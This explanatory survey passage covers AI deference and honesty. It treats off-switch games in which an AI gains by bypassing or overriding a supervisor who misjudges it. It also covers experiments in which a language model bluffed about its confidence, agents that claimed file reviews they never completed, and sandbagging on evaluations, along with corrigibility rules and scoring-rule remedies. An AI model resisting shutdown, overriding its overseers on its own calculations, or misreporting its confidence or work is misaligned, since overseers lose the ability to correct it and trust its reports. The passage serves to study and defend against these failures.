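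Some methods of steering people are manipulative. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes earlier work on robots that track trust, in which one type of simulated person does the opposite of what a robot advises when her trust is low. A robot could get such a person to do what it wants by recommending the opposite, but *ToP-ToM* warns that this kind of manipulation harms the relationship in the long run. Overruling people can harm it too. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) summarizes experiments in which a robot that always pursued the better goal performed best but lost users' trust. A robot that guided only the users who seemed willing to change did better than one that followed everyone, and users trusted the two about equally. In most of this work the AI and the person share a reward, so the AI gains nothing by exploiting her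 mistake at her expense.

An AI's explanation of its plan may not correct a user's wrong belief, because a minimally complete explanation contains only what makes the plan look better than the alternatives. Suppose an AI agent plans to move a company's database to a new server, and its user wrongly thinks she could undo the move. If every possible way of moving it is irreversible, that fact doesn't affect which plan is best, so the smallest explanation leaves it out. A minimally monotonic explanation may leave it out as well. The user would probably want to know this before agreeing to move the database at all. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that people find some explanations more valuable than others of the same size.

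Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) call the ability to withhold details very useful, and point out that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors. This is a fair defense of leaving out technical detail, but a good doctor also mentions a serious risk shared by every available treatment, because the patient might prefer no treatment. An AI could similarly add to its smallest explanation any fact that might make the person reject all of its plans. To do so, it would need to know what she cares about as well as what she believes.

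## Deference when people misjudge what the AI knows

When an AI can neither plan around a person's mistake nor correct it in time, the AI has to decide whether to let her stop it. In the original off-switch game, the AI loses nothing by deferring to a rational human, because she knows what the AI's proposed action is worth. That argument is weaker if the AI has information she lacks, and weaker still if she is wrong about what the AI knows.

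### A game with private information on both sides

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player see something that the other may not. The game has one round:

1. Chance picks a state of the world, and the human and the AI each observe something about it.
2. The AI disables its off switch and acts, switches itself off, or waits.
3. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off.
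4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

In one example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works properly on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoff is 0 if nobody runs the code. If somebody does, the payoffs are as follows.

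| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. Her answers stay the same, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well. The AI's best policy is therefore to bypass her half the time, even though she is rational and they want the same thing.

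They would do better still if the AI could tell her which code it had. She would then run only matching code, for an average of 2, and the AI could wait every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the AI can always wait without losing anything if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if the human knows everything it knows. If instead the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to wait.

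Expanding a narrow communication channel can make the AI wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the AI always waits with one set of possible messages, but almost never waits when one more message is added to that set.

### Better information can mean less deference

The AI does not necessarily wait more as the human learns more, even though it can always wait for a fully informed human. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the file example, which has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

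| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Computer runs 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the AI should wait for her decision with both types of code. She refuses if the digit is 1 and agrees if it is 2, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI should wait only with type B and run type A without asking. The average payoff is then 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited.

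The change comes from her choice on version 1.1. Once she can tell it apart from 1.0, she agrees to run code on it because the average payoff there is slightly positive. Waiting with type A code therefore no longer saves her from the loss of 2 on version 1.1, and it still gives up the gain of 1 on version 1.0.

Under optimal play, giving either player more information never lowers the average payoff, so in these games the human is better off when the AI waits less. Garber and colleagues still see reason for concern, because a model's payoff may leave out part of what a person wants. They also say they don't know how often such examples arise in practice.

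### Not knowing and being mistaken

The human in these games lacks information but has no false beliefs. She doesn't know which type of code the AI has, but she knows that each type is equally likely and that the AI can see which it is. Garber and colleagues assume that the structure of the game, including who observes what, is common knowledge. In optimal play she also acts as though she knows the AI's policy, so she can work out what it means when the AI waits.

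Suppose that, in the first file example, she wrongly thinks that the AI has checked her operating system as well as the code, and that it asks only about code that will work. She then approves every request, including the one that crashes version 1.0. The average payoff falls from 1.75 to (3 − 1 + 5 − 5)/4 = 0.5.

She could also make the opposite mistake and think the AI can't tell the two types of code apart. She then learns nothing from its question and decides based on the average payoff for her version. In this game she gives the same answers either way, so the mistake doesn't lower the payoff. But if the older code were worth 7 on version 1.0 instead of 3, she would calculate an average of 1 for that version and say yes to the newer code. The average payoff would then be 1.5, compared with 2.75 for a human who understood the question.

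Garber and colleagues study a human who behaves in this second way, though they attribute her behavior to limited reasoning rather than false beliefs. Like the fully cursed player described earlier, she ignores what she could learn from the AI's decision to wait. The usual guarantee about information fails because telling her more can lower the payoff. An AI that shares her goals could therefore do better by keeping her less informed. They leave for future work the case where the human and the AI start with different priors.

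Partially observable assistance games extend the problem to many steps, and one or both players may not see the whole state. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, a human who knows the game and the AI's policy can form *calibrated* beliefs about the world, meaning that events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. If she has only a prior over the AI's possible policies, her beliefs are calibrated as long as the prior is. If she misjudges what the AI can do, her prior is miscalibrated, so her beliefs about the world may not be calibrated either.

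In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt give conditions under which an AI in an assistance game never carries on when an attentive human would have stopped it. Two of them are that the AI knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks it to stop when carrying on would be better. A person who underrates the AI violates the second condition by asking it to stop when it would have succeeded.

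### When the AI expects her to be wrong

In the earlier example, the supervisor gains 10 if the AI is right and loses 20 if it is wrong, so her threshold for letting it proceed is a two-thirds chance that it is right. The AI estimates that it is right 90% of the time, which would give acting an expected value of 7. The supervisor believes the figure is 60% and will stop the AI, which yields 0. If she is correct, acting has an expected value of −2.

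Let *w* be the probability that the AI's estimate of itself is the correct one. Acting against her wishes is then worth

7*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 9*w* − 2,

which is positive whenever *w* is above 2/9, or about 22%. At *w* = 0.25, the AI thinks the supervisor is three times as likely to be right as it is, and acting still has a higher expected value than stopping.

The minimum *w* is low because her estimate of 60% is just below her threshold. If her estimate were 30%, acting would be worth −11 when she was right, and *w* would have to exceed 61%.

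If an AI assumed that a person knew the value of its action, it would treat her refusal as proof that the action was bad, and it would stop. An AI that modeled her more accurately would attribute the refusal to a belief that may be false. In earlier sections, modeling people's errors about AI helped the AI interpret goals and feedback correctly, but here it gives the AI a reason to resist being switched off.

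Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same tension in a more general setting in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). A human orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. It doesn't know what she wants, but it learns from her orders. They prove that obeying every order is the best policy only if she is perfectly rational. Otherwise the robot gains by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns, it ends up following only the orders that are best for her.

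The human in this model makes random mistakes, which the robot can average out over many orders. If she also had a false belief about the robot's abilities, averaging wouldn't remove the resulting errors, so the robot would need to learn that belief as well as her goals.

Milli and colleagues also found that the gain from disobedience can become a loss if the robot is wrong about what people care about. Suppose a robot thinks that only speed and cost matter, and it can take a fast cheap route, a slow expensive one or one that is average on both. Its owner orders the average route because she likes the view. No weights on speed and cost would make that route strictly the best, so the robot never takes it. In simulations, robots whose models left out features that mattered to people, as the view does here, obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed.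 Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

The AI can misread the supervisor's refusal in the same way. She may stop it because an error would embarrass her in front of a client, a risk the AI has never considered. It may then conclude that she refused because she has a low opinion of its ability, and go ahead.

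### Whether the AI is right about itself

The AI has to estimate *w*, and its estimate may be as biased as its opinion of its own reliability. It needs to know how often it is right about itself when the supervisor disagrees, which it can't infer from a good general record alone.

Suppose an AI rates itself 90% reliable on each of 100 tasks. This rating is correct for 80 of them, but the AI is only 60% reliable on the other 20. A supervisor with good judgment recognizes 18 of those 20, and wrongly doubts the AI on 4 of the 80. The two therefore disagree about 22 tasks, and the AI's rating is correct for only 4 of them, so *w* is 18% and acting on these tasks loses 0.36 on average. If the AI instead set *w* to 80%, the share of all 100 tasks for which its rating is correct, it would expect to gain 5.2.

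A worse supervisor might recognize only 10 of the 20 and doubt 16 of the 80. In that case *w* is 62%, and overriding her yields an average gain of about 3.5. Many people may be closer to this supervisor, given how poorly participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But an AI would struggle to find out which kind of supervisor it has, because when she stops a task, nobody sees how it would have turned out.

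Carey shows how much damage an error inside the AI can do. In his example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the reward function, so that the AI calculates 54 instead of −50. A faulty AI always takes the risky action, whatever the human tells it. It loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the most the human could gain. Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty AI calculates that it should ignore the command.

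The AI in Carey's example is uncertain about what the human wants, as the original off-switch argument recommends, but it does not doubt the formula that contains the error. An AI that calculated 9*w* − 2 with an inflated *w* would be in the same position.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to test its model. The robot obeys for a trial period and measures how often it would have chosen the ordered action after seeing only that order. A robot with a good model would nearly always have chosen that action, so a robot that often would have chosen differently should keep obeying. Carey replies that some errors pass this test. A robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one will count every order as correctly predicted, and may then choose the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown commands forever.

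### Large losses and cheap tests

The 2/9 figure also depends on the worst outcome being a loss of 20. Suppose acting also brings a 1% chance of losing 1,000, perhaps by wiping a database, if the AI has misjudged itself. Acting is then worth −12 in that case instead of −2, and *w* has to exceed 63%. For a possible loss of 10,000, *w* has to exceed 94%. In the off-switch game, acting also means disabling the switch, so the AI should count any later losses that the human could have prevented. These possible losses give a careful AI good reason to defer, but an AI that has overlooked the danger won't count it.

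The calculation also leaves out the option of gathering evidence. Suppose a trial run lowers the payoff by 0.2 and would show both of them whose estimate was right. The supervisor would then let the AI proceed if it was right, for a gain of 7, and stop it otherwise. The trial is worth 7*w* − 0.2, which is better than stopping or acting at once when *w* is between about 3% and 90%. Overriding her would therefore be the best choice only if the AI was more than about 90% sure that it was right.

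Demonstrating ability through action, as the table-clearing robots did, works the same way. A demonstration is less useful in an emergency, or when the only convincing test is the dangerous action itself. But in ordinary work, an AI that overrides its supervisor when it could run an easy test instead makes a bad choice even by its own calculation.

### Accepting shutdown as a fixed rule

All of these replies leave the decision to the AI's calculations. The alternative is to make the AI accept shutdown whatever it thinks of the person's judgment. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes older proposals that don't rely on the AI learning from the human. Under these proposals, designers can adjust the rewards so that the AI is indifferent to shutdown, or make it plan as if shutdown will never happen.

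Carey tried the simplest fix, an AI with a hard-coded response to the shutdown command. In his example, the human can order the safe action and then shut the AI down if it disobeys. A working AI scores 1 and a faulty one scores 0, for an average of 0.9. The fix fails if the AI can avoid situations where the command works. Making the AI indifferent to shutdown was also fragile. One version worked when avoiding the button had a small downside for the AI, but failed when avoiding it had a small benefit. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

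Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the AI five separate objectives in a strict order:

1. wait for the human's decision;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

Nayebi proves that in a version of Garber and colleagues' game, the AI always waits if the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. This holds whatever each player knows and however irrational the human is, and the value of *w* no longer matters. If the AI has to learn its objectives from data, the chance of a violation rises at most in proportion to the errors in learning and planning.

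In the first file example, always waiting in silence earns 1, while bypassing the human earns 1.75. But Nayebi's AI can also send messages, and if it truthfully tells the human which code it has, the average is 2, so following the rule loses nothing there. Following it loses more when the AI can't explain what it knows or the human doesn't believe it. The supervisor who wrongly believes the figure is 60% still loses 7 every time she stops the AI.

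The rule also doesn't help people who overrate the AI, because they approve tasks that they should stop. Nayebi proves that an AI can satisfy the shutdown conditions and still do harm on average. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the human stops the AI whenever stopping has the higher expected value given her information. People with false beliefs about the AI's capability don't satisfy that assumption.

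Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should lean towards obedience while their models are unreliable. This position is sensible for most orders but harder to defend for shutdown, because the people who would have to judge when an AI was ready to refuse might also misjudge what it can do.

Microsoft has drafted a fixed rule for its own models. In September 2026 it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is meant to guide development from 2027. A written rule is much weaker than Nayebi's proof, because developers still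 have to train models to follow it and test whether they do.

A dependable off switch can also reduce the loss from underestimating an AI. Suppose the supervisor could see halfway through a task whether it was going wrong, and stopping it then would limit the loss to 5 instead of 20. Her threshold for letting the AI start would fall from 67% to 33%, so she would let it start even though she believed it was right only 60% of the time. If it was actually right 90% of the time, they would gain 8.5 on average. If she thought the AI might refuse to stop, she would have to plan for the full loss of 20 and would not let it start.

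## When an AI gains from being misjudged

In most of the models described so far, the AI and the person share a reward. But some companies earn money each time someone uses their AI, and training can reward an AI whenever someone approves its work. Suppose an AI earns 1 each time the supervisor in the earlier example lets it proceed, whatever the outcome. If it is right only 40% of the time, she loses 8 on average whenever she allows an action, but the AI still earns 1. The AI therefore does better if she believes it is right 70% of the time, because that is just above the two-thirds threshold at which she lets it proceed.

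### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who has a new task in each round. She can do it herself, which takes effort *e* and always succeeds, or pay an AI a smaller fee *c* to try. Success is worth *r* to her. The AI keeps the fee even if it fails.

The user doesn't know how able or how honest the AI is. An able AI finds more of the tasks easy. An honest AI always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. Each round has four steps:

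1. The AI privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it.
2. It reports high or low confidence.
3. The user delegates the task or does it herself.
4. If she delegated, she sees whether the AI succeeded. If not, she learns nothing about how it would have done.

Doing the task herself is worth *r* − *e*. Delegating it to an AI that succeeds with probability *q* is worth *rq* − *c* on average. She should therefore delegate if

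*q* > 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

With *r* = 1, *e* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.60. In the paper's experiments, the AI succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. Delegating is therefore worth 0.75 for an easy task and 0.05 for a hard one, while the human gets 0.50 from doing either herself. With an honest report, she would know to delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones.

If some AIs bluff, her decision depends on both how honest and how able she thinks AIs are. Suppose she thinks half of all AIs are able. Able AIs find 80% of tasks easy and other AIs find 20% easy, so she expects half of all tasks to be easy. If strategic AIs always report high confidence and a share *h* of AIs are honest, a task is easy with probability 1/(2 − *h*) when the AI reports high confidence. This probability must be at least 9/14 for the expected success rate to reach 60%, so she delegates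 only if she thinks at least 44% of AIs are honest. If she thought 90% of AIs were able, she would delegate after a report of high confidence even if she thought none were honest.

One report can also make an AI seem more honest but less able. If strategic AIs never report low confidence, a low report proves that the AI is honest. But it also shows that the task is hard, which lowers the probability that the AI is able from 50% to 20%.

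### Why honest reporting breaks down

In the last round, a strategic AI with a hard task can claim high confidence and collect the fee, because it no longer needs the user's trust. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the first of two rounds either. Suppose the user expects every AI to tell the truth. If an AI claims high confidence and fails, she puts it down to bad luck, because even easy tasks sometimes fail. If it reports low confidence, she thinks less of its ability. A strategic AI with a hard task can therefore earn a fee and protect its reputation by lying.

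Once she expects some bluffing, she may stop trusting the AI after a failure. Let δ be the weight the AI puts on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next one. Bluffing on a hard task earns it δ*c* now. The bluff fails 85% of the time, and if a failure ends her trust, the AI then loses (1 − δ)*c*. In that case, it bluffs on every hard task if δ is above about 0.46, and only some of the time if δ is lower. If its reputation is good enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task whatever the value of δ.

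A strategic AI may also report low confidence on an easy task, though only in unusual conditions. This pays only if the user takes a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Suppose strategic AIs report high confidence on a share *a* of easy tasks and *b* of hard ones. High reports then follow easy tasks with probability *h* + (1 − *h*)*a* and hard tasks with probability (1 − *h*)*b*. For her to read the reports backwards, the second number must be at least as large as the first, which means

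*b* − *a* ≥ *h*/(1 − *h*).

Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting occurs only if the user believes honest AIs are a minority, and that it always comes with some bluffing on hard tasks. For example, if 20% of AIs are honest, strategic AIs must claim high confidence at least 25 percentage points more often on hard tasks than on easy ones.

### A language model plays the AI

The researchers gave the AI's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They stated the model's true chance of success in the prompt, either 85% or 15%, so it could not misreport out of ignorance. The model had to estimate its earnings from each report before choosing one. The researchers simulated the user with a formula, using 25 combinations of beliefs about honesty and ability. They also varied δ and collected about 4,000 reports in total.

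The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones, which it knew it would probably fail. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so 72% of the time in cases where an equilibrium AI would always bluff. When the user was certain to delegate, the model put the chance at 68% on average. The experiment could not test the theory of under-reporting because the model reported low confidence on so few easy tasks.

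Across five versions of the prompt, the model claimed high confidence on 56% to 86% of hard tasks. The paper's main results use the version with the lowest rate.

In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. It answered each question once outside the game and once inside it, which gave 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked inside the game |
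|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Share of answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Extra confidence when right, compared with when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Share right when stated confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 points, but only 3.5 points of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from a rise in wrong answers that the researchers could not explain. The drop in the third row is better evidence of strategic reporting, because it shows that users could learn much less from the model's confidence about which answers to trust.

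### What the user loses

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose over two rounds because of the reporting in the first experiment. They defined the gains from delegation as how much better a user would do with an honest AI than by doing everything herself. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of those gains. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how the AI reported could not recover that part.

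A simpler case shows the difference. Suppose a strategic AI always claims high confidence, and compare the user's average payoff per task.

| | Able AI | Less able AI |
|---|---|---|
| User does every task herself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI reports honestly | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| AI always claims high confidence and she believes it | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| AI always claims high confidence and she knows its habits and ability | 0.61 | 0.50 |

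A trusting user loses 0.36 when the less able AI bluffs, and she can recover 0.31 of that by refusing to delegate. With the able AI, she loses 0.09 however much she knows. Delegating to it is still worthwhile on average, but she can't tell which tasks to keep for herself.

The 68% figure depends partly on the assumption that strategic AIs always bluff in the second round, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. The researchers measured reports only in the first round. They also used the able AI's reports to stand in for those of less able AIs. When they tested a less able AI on 20 of the settings, with a different prompt, it bluffed 11 percentage points less often.

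### Knowing the rule but misjudging the AI

A user who knows how strategic AIs report can still do worse than one who believes every report. In the paper's example, all the AIs are able and strategic, and in the first round they bluff on half of their hard tasks. The user knows this bluffing rate, but thinks that only half of AIs are able and half are honest.

In the first round, the better-informed user and the trusting user both delegate whenever the AI reports high confidence, and each earns 0.655 on average. The better-informed user then stops delegating if the AI reported low confidence, or reported high confidence and failed, because she takes either as a sign of a poor AI. This happens 30.5% of the time. In the second round, the trusting user delegates everything and earns 0.61, while the better-informed user earns about 0.576.

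She loses because she applies a correct rule with wrong beliefs about the mix of AIs. Arghal and colleagues prove that knowing the rule never hurts a user whose beliefs about the mix are right. When they averaged over the language model's measured behavior and assumed that every AI was strategic, the trusting user did better once more than about 73% of AIs were able. Warning people that AIs exaggerate could therefore backfire if it leaves them underestimating how good the AIs are.

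### From the game to deployed assistants

The experimenters gave the model a motive to misreport through a prompt that offered it a fee, told it to maximize its earnings, called it strategic and said its reports need not match the truth. The results show that a model can misreport its confidence to pursue a goal it has been given, but not that ordinary assistants have such a goal. Arghal and colleagues argue that such a goal can arise without anyone designing it, because in other studies training on human feedback has made models manipulative and sycophantic.

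Deployed systems give misleading accounts of their work even without being offered a fee. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) reports a test in which twelve models were asked to review sets of files. Eight of the models ran in coding tools sold by their own developers. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

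Such claims can leave a user with the same false belief as a strategic report would, but they may have a different cause. An agent may lose track of what it has read, or training may have rewarded reports that sounded complete. In *Empty Commitments* (2026), assistants without the necessary tools promised to do, or claimed to have done, things like setting a reminder in 45.9% of responses. Telling the assistants their actual situation in the prompt lowered the rate. This suggests that some of these failures came from missing information, because a strategic AI would already have known its situation and would have had no reason to become more honest when told about it.

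Companies have a more obvious motive. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) considers networks in which AI agents hire one another based on advertised skills. The buyer sees the advertisement but not how reliable the agent is, so a provider can list a skill that its agent performs badly. Errors also accumulate along a chain of agents, so if three agents each do their part correctly 85% of the time, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

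### Rewarding accurate confidence

One remedy is to reward an AI for stating its chances accurately. A *scoring rule* scores a stated probability against what then happened. It is *proper* if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. By contrast, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a standard way to train reasoning models that rewards only correct answers, which gives a model no reason to express doubt.

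The Brier score, a common proper scoring rule, penalizes a forecast by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An AI that believes it has a 40% chance of success expects a penalty of 0.24 if it reports 40% and 0.33 if it reports 70%. The extra penalty is the square of the exaggeration, 0.3² = 0.09. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), training a language model with proper scoring rules improved its calibration on 965 forecasting questions it had not trained on.

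A scoring rule meant to keep an AI's forecasts honest can fail if the same report also earns the AI approval. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony to a banquet hall if rain is likely. If a relative of the weather forecaster owns the hall, the forecaster has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026), an AI below the approval bar exaggerates whenever approval is worth more to it than the extra penalty. Suppose the bar is a 60% chance of success and approval is worth 0.09. An AI with a 40% chance claims 60%, because doing so adds only 0.04 to its expected penalty.

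Boutilier's solution is to pay the expert an amount that cancels out its interest in the decision, but this requires knowing exactly how large that interest is. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) propose raising the approval threshold instead. Suppose a supervisor wants to approve every AI with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to each AI. She should approve only those that claim at least 70%. For an AI with a 40% chance, the penalty for claiming 70% equals the value of approval, and for a weaker AI the penalty is larger. AIs between 40% and 70% all exaggerate, but she still approves the ones she wanted to.

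This method also requires knowing the value of approval. If approval is worth 0.16, AIs with only a 30% chance of success will clear the bar. If it is worth more than 0.36, no bar works, because some AIs with less than a 40% chance would still gain by claiming certainty. That limit falls to 0.11 for a supervisor who needs a two-thirds chance of success, so a supervisor with a higher standard can use the method only with less self-interested AIs.

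### Testing AIs and recording outcomes

Outside testing helps a user judge an AI's ability without relying on the AI's own reports. In Arghal and colleagues' calculations with only strategic AIs, a trusting user lost 562% of the gains from delegation when none of the AIs were capable, but 36% when all were. (A loss above 100% means she would have been better off without an AI.) Screening out weak AIs would therefore prevent most of the loss, but a test of average ability doesn't show which tasks an AI will fail. An AI could also gain by doing badly on a test, for instance if a high score would lead to tighter restrictions. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models selectively underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities when researchers prompted or trained them to.

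Checking whether an AI's confidence is right on average can miss the problem too. The able AI in the game succeeds on 71% of tasks. If it reported 71% confidence on every task, its confidence would match its success rate, but a user with a 60% threshold would delegate everything, including the hard tasks. An auditor also needs to check that confidence is higher on the tasks the AI gets right, as the mathematics experiment did.

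Scores and audits are less reliable if they cover only the tasks that users delegate. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary proper scoring rules don't guarantee honesty when the outcome is visible only for the option chosen. For example, an AI with an 85% chance of success expects a Brier penalty of about 0.13 even if it reports that chance honestly. If it gets no penalty when the user does the task herself, and it values the fee at less than 0.13, it does better by claiming low confidence so that she doesn't delegate.

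A user could prevent this by having the AI attempt a random sample of the tasks she does herself. If she tested one in ten, she could give each result ten times the weight to make up for the ones she didn't see. At a fee of 0.1, this would cost an average of 0.01 for each task she kept. She would need a safe copy of the system to test tasks such as deleting files. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines audits that don't depend on the AI's reports with payments that offset its gain from being chosen. Language models exaggerated much less under this scheme when they had help calculating their payoffs. The scheme's guarantees do not cover rewards from outside the platform or collusion between agents.

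Even with a complete record, users need many outcomes to detect a small exaggeration. Lovén and colleagues give a bound under which, with a 5% chance of error in either direction, about 67 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 30 percentage points, but detecting one of 10 points could take about 600. A developer might replace the assistant before any one user had seen that many, so users would probably need to pool their records.
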